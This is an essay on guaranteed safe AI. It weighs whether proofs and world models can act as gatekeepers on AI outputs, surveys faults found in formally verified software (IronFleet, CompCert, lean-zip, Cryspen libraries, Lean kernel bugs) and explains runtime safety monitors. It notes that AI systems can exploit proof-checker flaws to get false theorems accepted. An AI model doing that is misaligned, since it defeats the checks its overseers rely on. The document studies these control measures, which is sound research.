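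The closest example Dickson found is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure the software would not fail because of its own bugs. The check did not cover the descent to the surface, or a short circuit or faulty transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that programming accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent.

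Like Fetzer, Dickson holds that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, but his conclusion is more practical. He thinks engineers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. His example is self-driving cars. Lives are at stake, companies have spent heavily, and engineers use verification to check the cars' onboard models, yet no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash.

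Ammann answers that a short guarantee can be enough if the system has something safe to fall back on. Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot, and a simple verified controller can always brake it to a halt within two metres. Before each move, a checker has to prove only that the robot will still have two clear metres ahead afterwards. If the checker can't prove that, the simple controller takes over while there is room to stop. The AI can then run for years on proofs that each cover only the next second. This is a good answer for machines that can stop safely, but a strand of DNA that has left the building has no such fallback.

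Dickson worries mainly that the gravest threats involve bodies and minds, which are the hardest things to model. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating them all for a year would take about a billion billion times as much computation, even if every human cell were as simple as that one. A model of a chatbot's effects would have to include the people who read its replies, and the modeller cannot know whether a reply will end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. Even defining misinformation is hard, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

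A perfect model would also need data about the particular body or brain it describes. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of one human brain after years of work, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate a map of a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes and describe only one person.

Ammann replies that these two arguments assume exact forecasts, whereas a cautious model needs only bounds. She is right, but someone still has to find useful bounds on how a body or a mind will behave.

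Dickson has another objection that would stand even if the model were perfect. Suppose a laboratory buys a synthesiser with a valid proof that a machine of that design cannot make smallpox. The buyer can check the proof on a laptop. It is much harder to check that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring, no manufacturing defects and no hidden back door. The buyer would need the full design and have to take the machine apart. Someone using a chatbot on a company's server cannot inspect anything. Dickson expects the proofs to require continuous physical inspections that AI companies are unlikely to allow, although proponents had said anybody could audit them.

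Ammann proposes using cryptographic signatures to tie each proof to a particular machine. A signature can show who vouched for a machine but not what is inside it, and Ammann grants that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

After the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024, a commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anybody could have proved that the ship would not lose power. The proof would be impossibly hard with a model built from basic physics, and trivial with one built from the circuit diagram, because power supplies on a diagram never fail. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. He asked why the ship had no anchor that dropped automatically and why no tugs were guiding it. These are sensible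 questions, but people can ask them without a proof. The commenter added that a proof about the design would not stop managers from removing safety features, shipyards from cutting corners or crews from ignoring the manual. Omohundro agreed that this was true today, but he expects robots to eventually do much of the work, with digital records that people can verify.

### A DNA synthesiser that makes nothing harmful

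Both sceptics used the DNA synthesiser as an example of how far the promises go beyond the science. Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring the machine to verify that the DNA it makes is safe for humans meant asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is unknown, and that biologists recently found that some of it forms rectangles in the gut but have hardly any idea what it does there.

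Omohundro answered that he had never proposed that a machine should judge which sequences are safe. He wanted a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences and a synthesiser that makes only those. Ammann defended the cautious bound on whether a virus can get into human cells, so the two sides were discussing three separate theorems.

| | Dickson's reading | Omohundro's list | Ammann's bound |
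|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof would show | Nothing the machine makes can harm a person | The machine makes only sequences on the list | A given virus cannot get into human cells |
| What it assumes | A full model of viruses and human bodies, with the data to run it | The board chose well, the machine matches its description, and permitted pieces stay harmless when someone joins them | The model includes every way into a cell and never misses a real interaction |
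| What it would forbid | Only harmful sequences | Everything the board has not approved | Anything that can enter cells, including some gene therapies |

Dickson's reading would be the best of the three if anyone could carry it out, because it would stop no useful work. But it has to cover every route to harm. A sequence might encode a new virus, or someone might use gene editing to insert it into a person's cells. Dickson thinks only a simulation of the virus and the body over several years could show whether a sequence is harmful, and that nobody will be able to run one soon.

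The proof for Omohundro's list doesn't involve biology. It has to show that the machine builds a sequence only if it is on the list, no matter who asks or how cleverly. That is a claim about software and a fairly simple device, so it is much more like the proof about seL4 than like a simulation of a body. The board has to judge the biology instead. Its members can approve sequences that scientists have used safely for years, but they have little to go on with a new one. Almost every sequence is new, because a strand 200 letters long can take 4²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹²⁰, and any list will leave out practically all of them. Hatfield-Dodds had suggested that proponents try to specify safety for a biology laboratory without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on both genetic engineering and pandemic prevention. The list would fail that exercise, although it might suit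 a company that makes the same few products every day.

Ammann's bound comes closest to answering Dickson, because it covers sequences nobody has tried. It rests on the protein-by-protein comparison that proponents offer as an example of a cautious model. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, there would be 90,000 pairs to model. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which is far easier to simulate than a whole body. The risk lies in the domain assumption that a virus can get in only through one of these pairs. Influenza viruses, for example, attach to a sugar on the cell's surface, so a model that included only the bare proteins could miss them. The bound also doesn't cover harms that don't begin with a virus entering a cell, such as those from a toxin gene. Ammann would use the bound as part of a larger system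 in which scientists flag every sequence that might help something enter cells, develop antibodies against each threat, and refuse to make the sequences for which they have none. She says this is too hard for now.

Dickson had therefore refuted a theorem that Omohundro did not want to prove, though he had not invented it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, discusses keeping the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence below a cautious limit, and harmful uses include much more than infection. The list and the bound are both worth having, but neither would prove that the synthesiser makes nothing harmful.

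### Harm to systems nobody has described

Another commenter in the same discussion, who strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs, explained why the difficulty is not confined to biology. Programmers can prove facts about the program itself, such as that it never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But suppose the specification also requires that the program never damage any other system. Somewhere on the internet, a server runs an old version of the database MySQL with an undiscovered bug that a certain series of ordinary requests triggers. The program must avoid sending that series, but whoever writes the specification doesn't know what it is.

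A specification that instead covered every possible outside system could be met only by a program that sends nothing, because any message would break some possible system. If the specification covers only the systems that people have described, it will leave out the undiscovered bug. The commenter thought that no known verification technique could solve this problem. And a database is an easy case, since its code is at least written down.

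Omohundro suggests proving that one particular database keeps its data safe whatever messages arrive, instead of proving that a program cannot harm any database. This has the form of an ordinary verification problem, with one known program and every possible input. It is a good reply for software, and it explains why he talks mostly about rebuilding infrastructure so that AI cannot attack it. The old systems will remain exposed until they are replaced, and Omohundro accepts that people may die during the transition. The approach does not carry over to the synthesiser or the chatbot, because nobody can redesign a human cell or a reader to withstand every input.

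### What the defenders concede

Some of the sceptics' points are no longer in dispute. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. One simple method tracks the range of values each quantity could take. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated, although the answer is always 0. Over billions of operations, the ranges can become so wide that they rule nothing out. Omohundro pointed out that better methods track how the quantities are related, but he agreed that verifying the networks behind today's chatbots this way is probably impractical. This is why guaranteed safe AI checks the AI's outputs.

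Like Dalrymple, Ammann recommends the method for well-understood, non-chaotic subjects such as electricity grids, and not for chatbots. She also rules out any AI clever enough to discover new laws of physics, and cases where the result depends on what particular people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. She describes the approach as one part of a wider effort and does not promise complete safety.

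These limits fit awkwardly with the AI Ammann has in mind, which includes systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if such an AI were instead given only tasks with a single provably correct solution. Ammann's essay does not give a figure.

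In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates of guaranteed safe AI discuss its feasibility in closed, well-understood domains that leave out natural language, but argue for its importance by citing the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI. He acknowledged that these are often different people, but the complaint is fair to the literature as a whole. In the abstract of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives inadequate, and it is hard to see how a method that leaves out chatbots could replace the methods companies now use on them.

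Ammann links the two claims by suggesting that many narrow guarantees could together reduce the danger, because an AI or a terrorist could do less damage if the power grid and the software that runs it were secure. Proofs could also help rivals cooperate by showing, for instance, that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about its work. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it is much more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's claim to have the only path.

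Hatfield-Dodds also complained that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if proponents believed in their guarantee. This complaint is less fair, because the guarantee depends on a model, and monitoring can sometimes show that the model is wrong. His stronger worry is that limiting AI to verified tools would not last. He expects somebody to ask the tool which action would be best, connect the answer to a robot and repeat, and he thinks this simple loop is all that separates a tool from an agent.

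### The lock and the programme

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) proposed projects to test the approach, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt the lock, or that the attempt would fail. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, ignoring a tie, Hatfield-Dodds expects a profit only if he is more than about 91 per cent sure of winning, while his opponent needs only about a 9 per cent chance.

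Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified lock design and at least three copies of the lock. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced one. *Defeating The Works By Design's Unpickable Lock* (Hackaday, 2026) covers the defeat of a lock that was called unpickable but apparently had no proof. Some readers doubted that an unpickable lock could exist, since good enough instruments might detect from outside anything that happens inside a lock. Another reader thought one could exist if the attacker's effort were limited; a theorem would have to state that limit.

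The larger test was the programme that Dalrymple directs for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) promised a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. ARIA's *funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible domains, and says the programme's success depends on showing that its gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

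In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple's programme dropped its plan to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning it needed. The last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that the programme's director expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *safeguarded ai programme thesis v2* also cites the pace of AI progress as a reason for revising the original plan, which was to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove things about widely used software and hardware, including the code on millions of Android devices.

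ARIA's reason for the change was that AI had become better than expected, not that the sceptics were right. But the new projects are mostly about computers, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already thought verification was useful. Even if all eight succeed, they will provide little evidence about world models of anything else. When Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI vaporware in 2025, a defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that nobody had promised large projects so soon. That paper is now two and a half years old, and there seems to be no published demonstration of a physical system under the kind of gatekeeper it describes.

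Both sides agree that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, and that every guarantee about the world depends on a model. They disagree about whether, in areas where a capable AI could do great harm, people can write a model that allows for everything that might happen and still leaves the AI something useful to do. Ammann thinks they can in enough areas to reduce the danger meaningfully. Hatfield-Dodds finds the idea laughable. Dickson expects the worst threats to involve human bodies and minds, and he thinks nobody will have such a model of those in time.

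## Where formally verified software has failed

The sceptics are predicting the failure of world models that nobody has written yet. There is better evidence about ordinary verified software, because people have spent years attacking it and reporting what went wrong. Most of the reports also record where the fault was, so we can ask how often real faults come from each of the four places: the proof and its tools, the model of the machine, the model of the surroundings, and the specification.

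### The code around the proof

The most systematic study concerns distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even if some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, and built a tool that imitated an unreliable network and disk by duplicating and reordering messages and interrupting writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

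"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system, or in the library and runtime beneath it. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement, and found none. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

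The shim-layer bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from the network always returns a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm requires a reliable network, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang, even though the systems were meant to survive crashes.

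CompCert, the verified C compiler, had the same weakness. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and suspected any compiler whose output differed from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

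Six of CompCert's wrong translations came from its unverified front end, which reads the program and works out the types of its numbers. For example, the condition "−1 is at most (1 and x)" is always true, because the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, but CompCert's version returned false. Two other bugs came from the model of the processor, and there were a few crashes. In the middle end, where compilers optimise the program, Csmith found 49 bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM but none in CompCert, whose optimisations are verified. Yang and colleagues then ran Csmith on a newer version of CompCert for the equivalent of six years on one processor and found no wrong translations. By then, partly because of their reports, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end.

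*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the same kind of test, done in April 2026 on code written by AI. Ten AI agents had produced lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved among other things that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent attacking the code, would not learn that it was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of malformed input, for about 19 hours and nearly 106 million executions. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on compression software.

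None of this broke the verified code, but the agent found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. It accepted whatever size an archive's header gave, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs.

The largest collection of such faults in 2026 came from libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, the company where Bhargavan works. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code. One was a byte-order mistake on some machines that caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's messaging protocol. Another let a counter wrap round to zero, so the library reused a number that must never repeat under the same key. With one common cipher, an attacker who sees such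 a repetition can forge messages.

Bhargavan replied that over the past decade bugs had repeatedly appeared in wrappers, platform-specific code and other unverified parts, while large verified components stayed free of them. HACL* fits this pattern. Most of its bugs came from 1,800 lines of unverified C code, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate a proven property only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one, whereas in unverified code one mistake is enough.

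### Errors in the model of the machine

CompCert's other two wrong translations came from a gap in its model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function has 16 bits for the amount, which allows at most 32,768 bytes. The model left out this limit, and the compiler generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes. The developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such numbers. It did, so a user would have received an error message instead of a faulty program.

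The leading server in a group running Verdi could crash inside code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each log entry that another server has missed, and each call uses memory. Coq's logic sets no limit on memory, but a real server has one, and the leading server could exceed it when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

The fault in Lean's runtime resembles the wrap-round error in the valve example. When a program asks for n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a vast amount of data into 23 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 had this fault. Proofs about Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the fault.

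Some of Cryspen's code uses special instructions on Intel processors, and the proofs rely on a written description of what these instructions do. One of the errors that Kobeissi found was in this description. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's company, it described one multiplication incorrectly, which made the axioms about that multiplication false. Proofs that depend on those axioms therefore give no assurance.

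### Specifications that were wrong or too weak

IronFleet's code acted only once on a repeated request, but its specification did not require this. Clients usually resend a request when they get no reply, so a server without this protection might charge a customer twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. They also proved that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single request to change it.

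IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that, as they understood the consistency property they had proved, it did not include acting exactly once. They added a comment to the code to say so. The difference in definition matters to a programmer who builds a payment system on IronFleet and assumes that the property does include acting exactly once.

Two of the errors in Cryspen's work were plain mistakes in the specification. The American standard for one encryption algorithm includes a decompression step that multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is right for the compression step next to it, where the divisor is 3,329. With a divisor of 2 and an input of 0, the specification gave 832 where the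 standard gives 0. In the other mistake, the specification of encryption added a polynomial in a transformed representation to polynomials in the ordinary one without first converting it back.

In both cases the running code was right and the specification was wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen) traces both mistakes to the first version of the specification, in August 2024. An attempt to prove that the code met the specification should have failed and exposed them, but they lasted for a year and a half.

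### Proofs that nobody ran

They lasted because Cryspen's build system accepted some proofs without checking them. Its list of modules to skip included the one that linked the encryption code to the specification. By default, it also skipped modules whose proofs were slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed this setting. One of the slow modules contained a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit case without changing the number. The project's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave a weaker status.

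Before Symbolic Software published these three errors, Bhargavan had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code and that Cryspen reran its proofs whenever the code changed. The first claim is still true in a narrow sense, because the running code was correct in all three cases. But some of the code that Cryspen had described as verified had not been verified, and users who trusted the documentation would not have known. Kobeissi has harshly criticized Cryspen and runs a firm that publishes cryptographic audits, so it is reasonable to allow for some bias. That matters less than usual here because readers can check for themselves, for example, that a 12-bit number may not fit into one bit.

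Cryspen fixed the two departures from the signature standard that Kobeissi had reported in its running code in early March. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides firmly with Kobeissi, reports that the company later filed its own security advisories and quotes Bhargavan conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories". By April Kobeissi had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) then examined Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the proof checker's language, and argued that insecure code could pass through it as verified. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, though the projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what they had proved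 and in whether they reran the proofs automatically.

IronFleet's build tool would approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The tool read the verifier's output only as far as the line that counted errors. If the prover crashed, the count was zero and the crash message came after it. The copy of the prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because somebody had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found that the serious tool bugs were all in code around the verifier's reasoning core.

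### False theorems in Lean

In July 2026 a fault turned up in the core, or kernel, of the proof assistant Lean. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the proof and reported that it used no extra axioms. Three days later another user traced the proof to a missing check in the way the kernel handled certain definitions of data types. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, submitted a correction the same day, and the next day's test version included it. Brossard, who recounts these events in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1 in what was then the latest stable release.

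Nobody is likely to have triggered this bug by accident, because it took a carefully engineered coincidence inside the kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé wrote that an honest Coq user would hardly ever trigger such a bug unawares, and the same applies to Lean. That reassurance doesn't cover a person or an AI trying to get a false theorem accepted. De Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting such flaws.

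A second flaw, in September, was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found it while testing a new method of code review with an AI model. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting point is extremely far past the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets users prove a claim by running compiled code, so the company could prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty. From that contradiction it derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days.

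Readers could have caught the September proof by having Lean list the axioms it depends on, because a proof that relies on compiled code has an extra one. Anyone who accepted only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected it. The July proof had no extra axiom, and it also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker. A second checker catches a mistake only if its own programmers did not make the same one, and Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Trail of Bits still recommends developing more kernels, which is reasonable, since each new one might lack the flaws of the others. Neither report names a theorem proved in good faith that turned out to be false.

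### Attacks on verified vehicles

The best evidence in favour of verification comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017 to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the vehicles were tested. A "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks to attack each version, with access to the source code and all the design documents. The team could attack only from a distance, and the rules assumed that the hardware was correct.

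The original vehicles did badly against the red team, which connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter. The engineers then rewrote most of the software and proved that it was free of memory errors, discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. After another six weeks, the red team had not got in.

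For the next, harder test, the engineers used seL4 to divide the communications computer into two partitions, with the critical software in one and an ordinary Linux system running a camera application in the other. They gave the red team full control of the Linux side. During a flight the team destroyed the camera application but could not get out of its partition or affect the flying. DARPA reports that the red team also failed in a final attack on Little Bird with two test pilots on board. At the DEF CON hacking convention in 2021, DARPA invited anyone to try to break into the quadcopter, and according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, no one succeeded.

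It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the engineers also gave it a new processor, a new operating system and authenticated messages. Those changes might have stopped some of the same attacks without any proofs. The result with the Linux partition is better evidence for the proofs, because the attackers started inside it and the seL4 proofs are about keeping partitions apart.

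*The Fracture Project* (2017), the report by Draper Laboratory's red team, is less triumphant than DARPA's account. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack, but lists remaining weaknesses. An aircraft could leave its geofence, a boundary enforced by software, because the specification did not match what people intuitively wanted. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had poorly modelled how fast it could slow down. Some users misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and ended up with insecure systems. Draper also found weaknesses in communications security, much of which the programme had left out of scope from early on.

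The ground vehicle is the clearest case in this record of a false assumption about physical behaviour. The Warsaw accident was similar, but the false assumption there was about the landing gear.

### What the record supports

The table sorts the faults from the four projects that have counts. Faults in unverified code have their own row. For seL4 they came under the model of the machine, because the proof assumes that the unverified code works, but here they would far outnumber the other faults in that row.

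| Where the fault was | Distributed systems (2017) | CompCert (2011) | lean-zip (2026) | libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the proof | 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 26 |
| Model of the machine | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Proof and tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Specification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model of the surroundings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 16 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 39 |

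Some of the table's classifications are debatable. Chapar's lost and duplicated messages could count as a fault in the model of the surroundings, since the network is outside the program. The table omits CompCert's crashes, whose source Yang and colleagues did not locate, and the two Lean flaws, because they did not arise in a particular verified product.

Two-thirds of the faults were in code that nobody had proved anything about. No proved program broke its theorem while the machine and the tools behaved as the proof assumed. A valid proof guarantees that, so the result mainly shows that proof tools have rarely accepted a false proof about a real program. This is still useful to know, because De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected long proofs that nobody had read to be full of mistakes. The lean-zip test is good evidence here, since the attacking agent did not know which code had proofs and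 so had no reason to avoid the proved code.

The empty row is misleading because compilers and cryptographic libraries interact little with the physical world, so they depend on few assumptions about it that could be false. When the HACMS engineers verified software for vehicles, the red team's short list included a fault caused by such an assumption.

MacKenzie (1994), in *Computer-related accidental death*, sorted the causes of fatal accidents into physical faults, software errors and problems in the interaction between people and computers. His cases came from medicine, aviation, the armed forces, robots and other industrial plant. He attributed 3 per cent of the deaths to software errors, the figure Daniel Jackson quotes. If that is right, perfect proofs of every program could have prevented only about one death in thirty, unless the proofs also covered how people used the machines.

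The count is more than thirty years old, and cars and hospitals now use far more software. The low share may also reflect how hard engineers work on programs that can kill. MacKenzie raised the possibility that fears about computers are self-negating prophecies, because people who think computers are dangerous take precautions, and fewer people die. So the figure does not show that bugs in critical programs are harmless.

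None of these studies gives a reliable failure rate for verified software. Thirty-nine faults from a handful of projects is a small sample, and the projects did not receive equal scrutiny. Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified prototypes for bugs, then compared the results with 555 bugs that people had reported in four unverified systems over a year. Twelve of the reported bugs were in protocols, with at least one in each system. This is encouraging for verification, but Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. The unverified systems had many more users and features, and 390 of their bugs were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked.

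The comparison of compilers is fairer, since every compiler was tested on the same random programs. But CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, so there are fewer places for errors, and code from GCC at a common setting runs about 12 per cent faster. Csmith generated no programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the six years of clean testing did not cover these features.

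Derek Jones (2017) made a more basic objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Jones argued that formally verified software should be compared with software checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable result for the same resources. By Fisher and colleagues' figures, seL4 took two person-years to design and write and eleven more to prove correct. Nobody knows how good the kernel would have been if its developers had spent those eleven person-years on testing and review. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug they reported cost less than $1,000 to find, so the money spent on the proof would have bought a great deal of testing, although bugs get harder to find as the easy ones disappear.

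An experiment could answer Jones. Several pairs of teams would write the same program from the same standard with the same budget, one team in each pair using proof and the other using testing and review. Independent testers who did not know which method each team had used would then attack each program for the same number of hours. Compression would be a good subject, since lean-zip took ten AI agents and the tests took a weekend.

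We would learn little from the experiment about sensors, brakes or people. That would require records of verified systems in ordinary service, with the hours of use, the amount of code inside and outside the proof, and where each fault was. The records should also include faults that never hurt anyone, such as CompCert's oversized instruction. MacKenzie was already calling for systematic data on computer-related accidents in 1994.

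## Whether a model can be checked against the physical system it describes

Engineers can check a model of a brake by measuring what the brake does and seeing whether the model's equations allow it. This is less direct than comparing a program with its specification, since those are both texts. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start from a model of a controller and its physical surroundings that has already been proved safe, and derive from it a condition on successive measurements. They prove that as long as every new measurement meets the condition, the safety property proved of the model also holds for the real system.

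### A monitor for a braking car

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. Every half second its controller measures the speed v, in metres per second, and the distance d to the wall, in metres, and then either holds the speed or brakes. In the model, holding never increases the speed, and braking reduces it by at least 5 metres per second every second. So the car can always stop within v²/10 metres. The controller may hold the speed only if d is at least v²/10 + v/2, where v/2 is the distance the car covers before the next decision. Otherwise it must brake.

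If d is at least v²/10 at the start, the car never hits the wall.

1. If the controller holds the speed, the car covers at most v/2 metres, which leaves at least v²/10.
2. If the controller brakes, each metre of braking reduces v²/10 by at least 1, so d stays at least as large as v²/10.
3. So d is never less than v²/10, and the car can reach the wall only at a speed of zero.

The real car behaves like the model if, for any two successive measurements, some run of the model leads from the first to the second. Written out in full, this condition contains the equations of motion and is too slow to evaluate on the road. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to reduce it beforehand to simple arithmetic. The prover tries to show that the model can always get from one measurement to the next. It cannot show this in general, because the answer depends on the actual numbers, and the parts left unproved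 become the condition that the car's computer checks. For half a second of braking, the parts that matter for safety are these, unless the car has already stopped:

- the speed has fallen by at least 2.5 metres per second;
- the car has covered at most v/2 − 0.625 metres, where v is its speed at the start of the half second.

If every pair of measurements passes, the model could have produced the whole sequence. The proof covers everything the model can do, so each measured state is safe.

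Simpler monitors could raise the alarm too late. One that checked only whether the car had reached the wall would raise it during the crash, and one that checked only whether d was still at least v²/10 would raise it when the car might already be unable to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors on a simulated water tank whose controller acted every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow. A monitor that checked its commands rejected this one and drained the tank instead. Later, the simulation added a small inflow that was not in the model. The controller's commands were still acceptable, so the first monitor could not detect the problem. A second monitor, which compared the water level with the model, detected it at the next check, in time to keep the water below the tank's limit.

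### When the road gives less grip

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, with 52 metres to the wall. The rule requires 50 metres, so the controller keeps the speed constant. Half a second later there are 42 metres left and the controller brakes. The table compares a road with the lowest grip the model allows and a wet road on which braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second every second.

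| | Road as in the model | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor while the car holds its speed | passes | passes |
| Speed after half a second of braking | 17.5 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Monitor after half a second of braking | passes | **alarm** |
| Distance left to the wall | 32.6 m | 32.5 m |
| Distance the car still needs to stop | 30.6 m | 40.5 m |
| Result | stops 2 m short of the wall | hits the wall at 8 m/s |

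The monitor satisfies the theorem, since every state that passed was safe. But when the alarm comes, the car is already 8 metres short of the room it needs to stop, and the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. While the car held its speed, the wet road and the dry road produced the same measurements, so the monitor could not detect the difference in grip until the car braked. Drivers who tap the brakes on a frosty morning are testing the grip before they need it.

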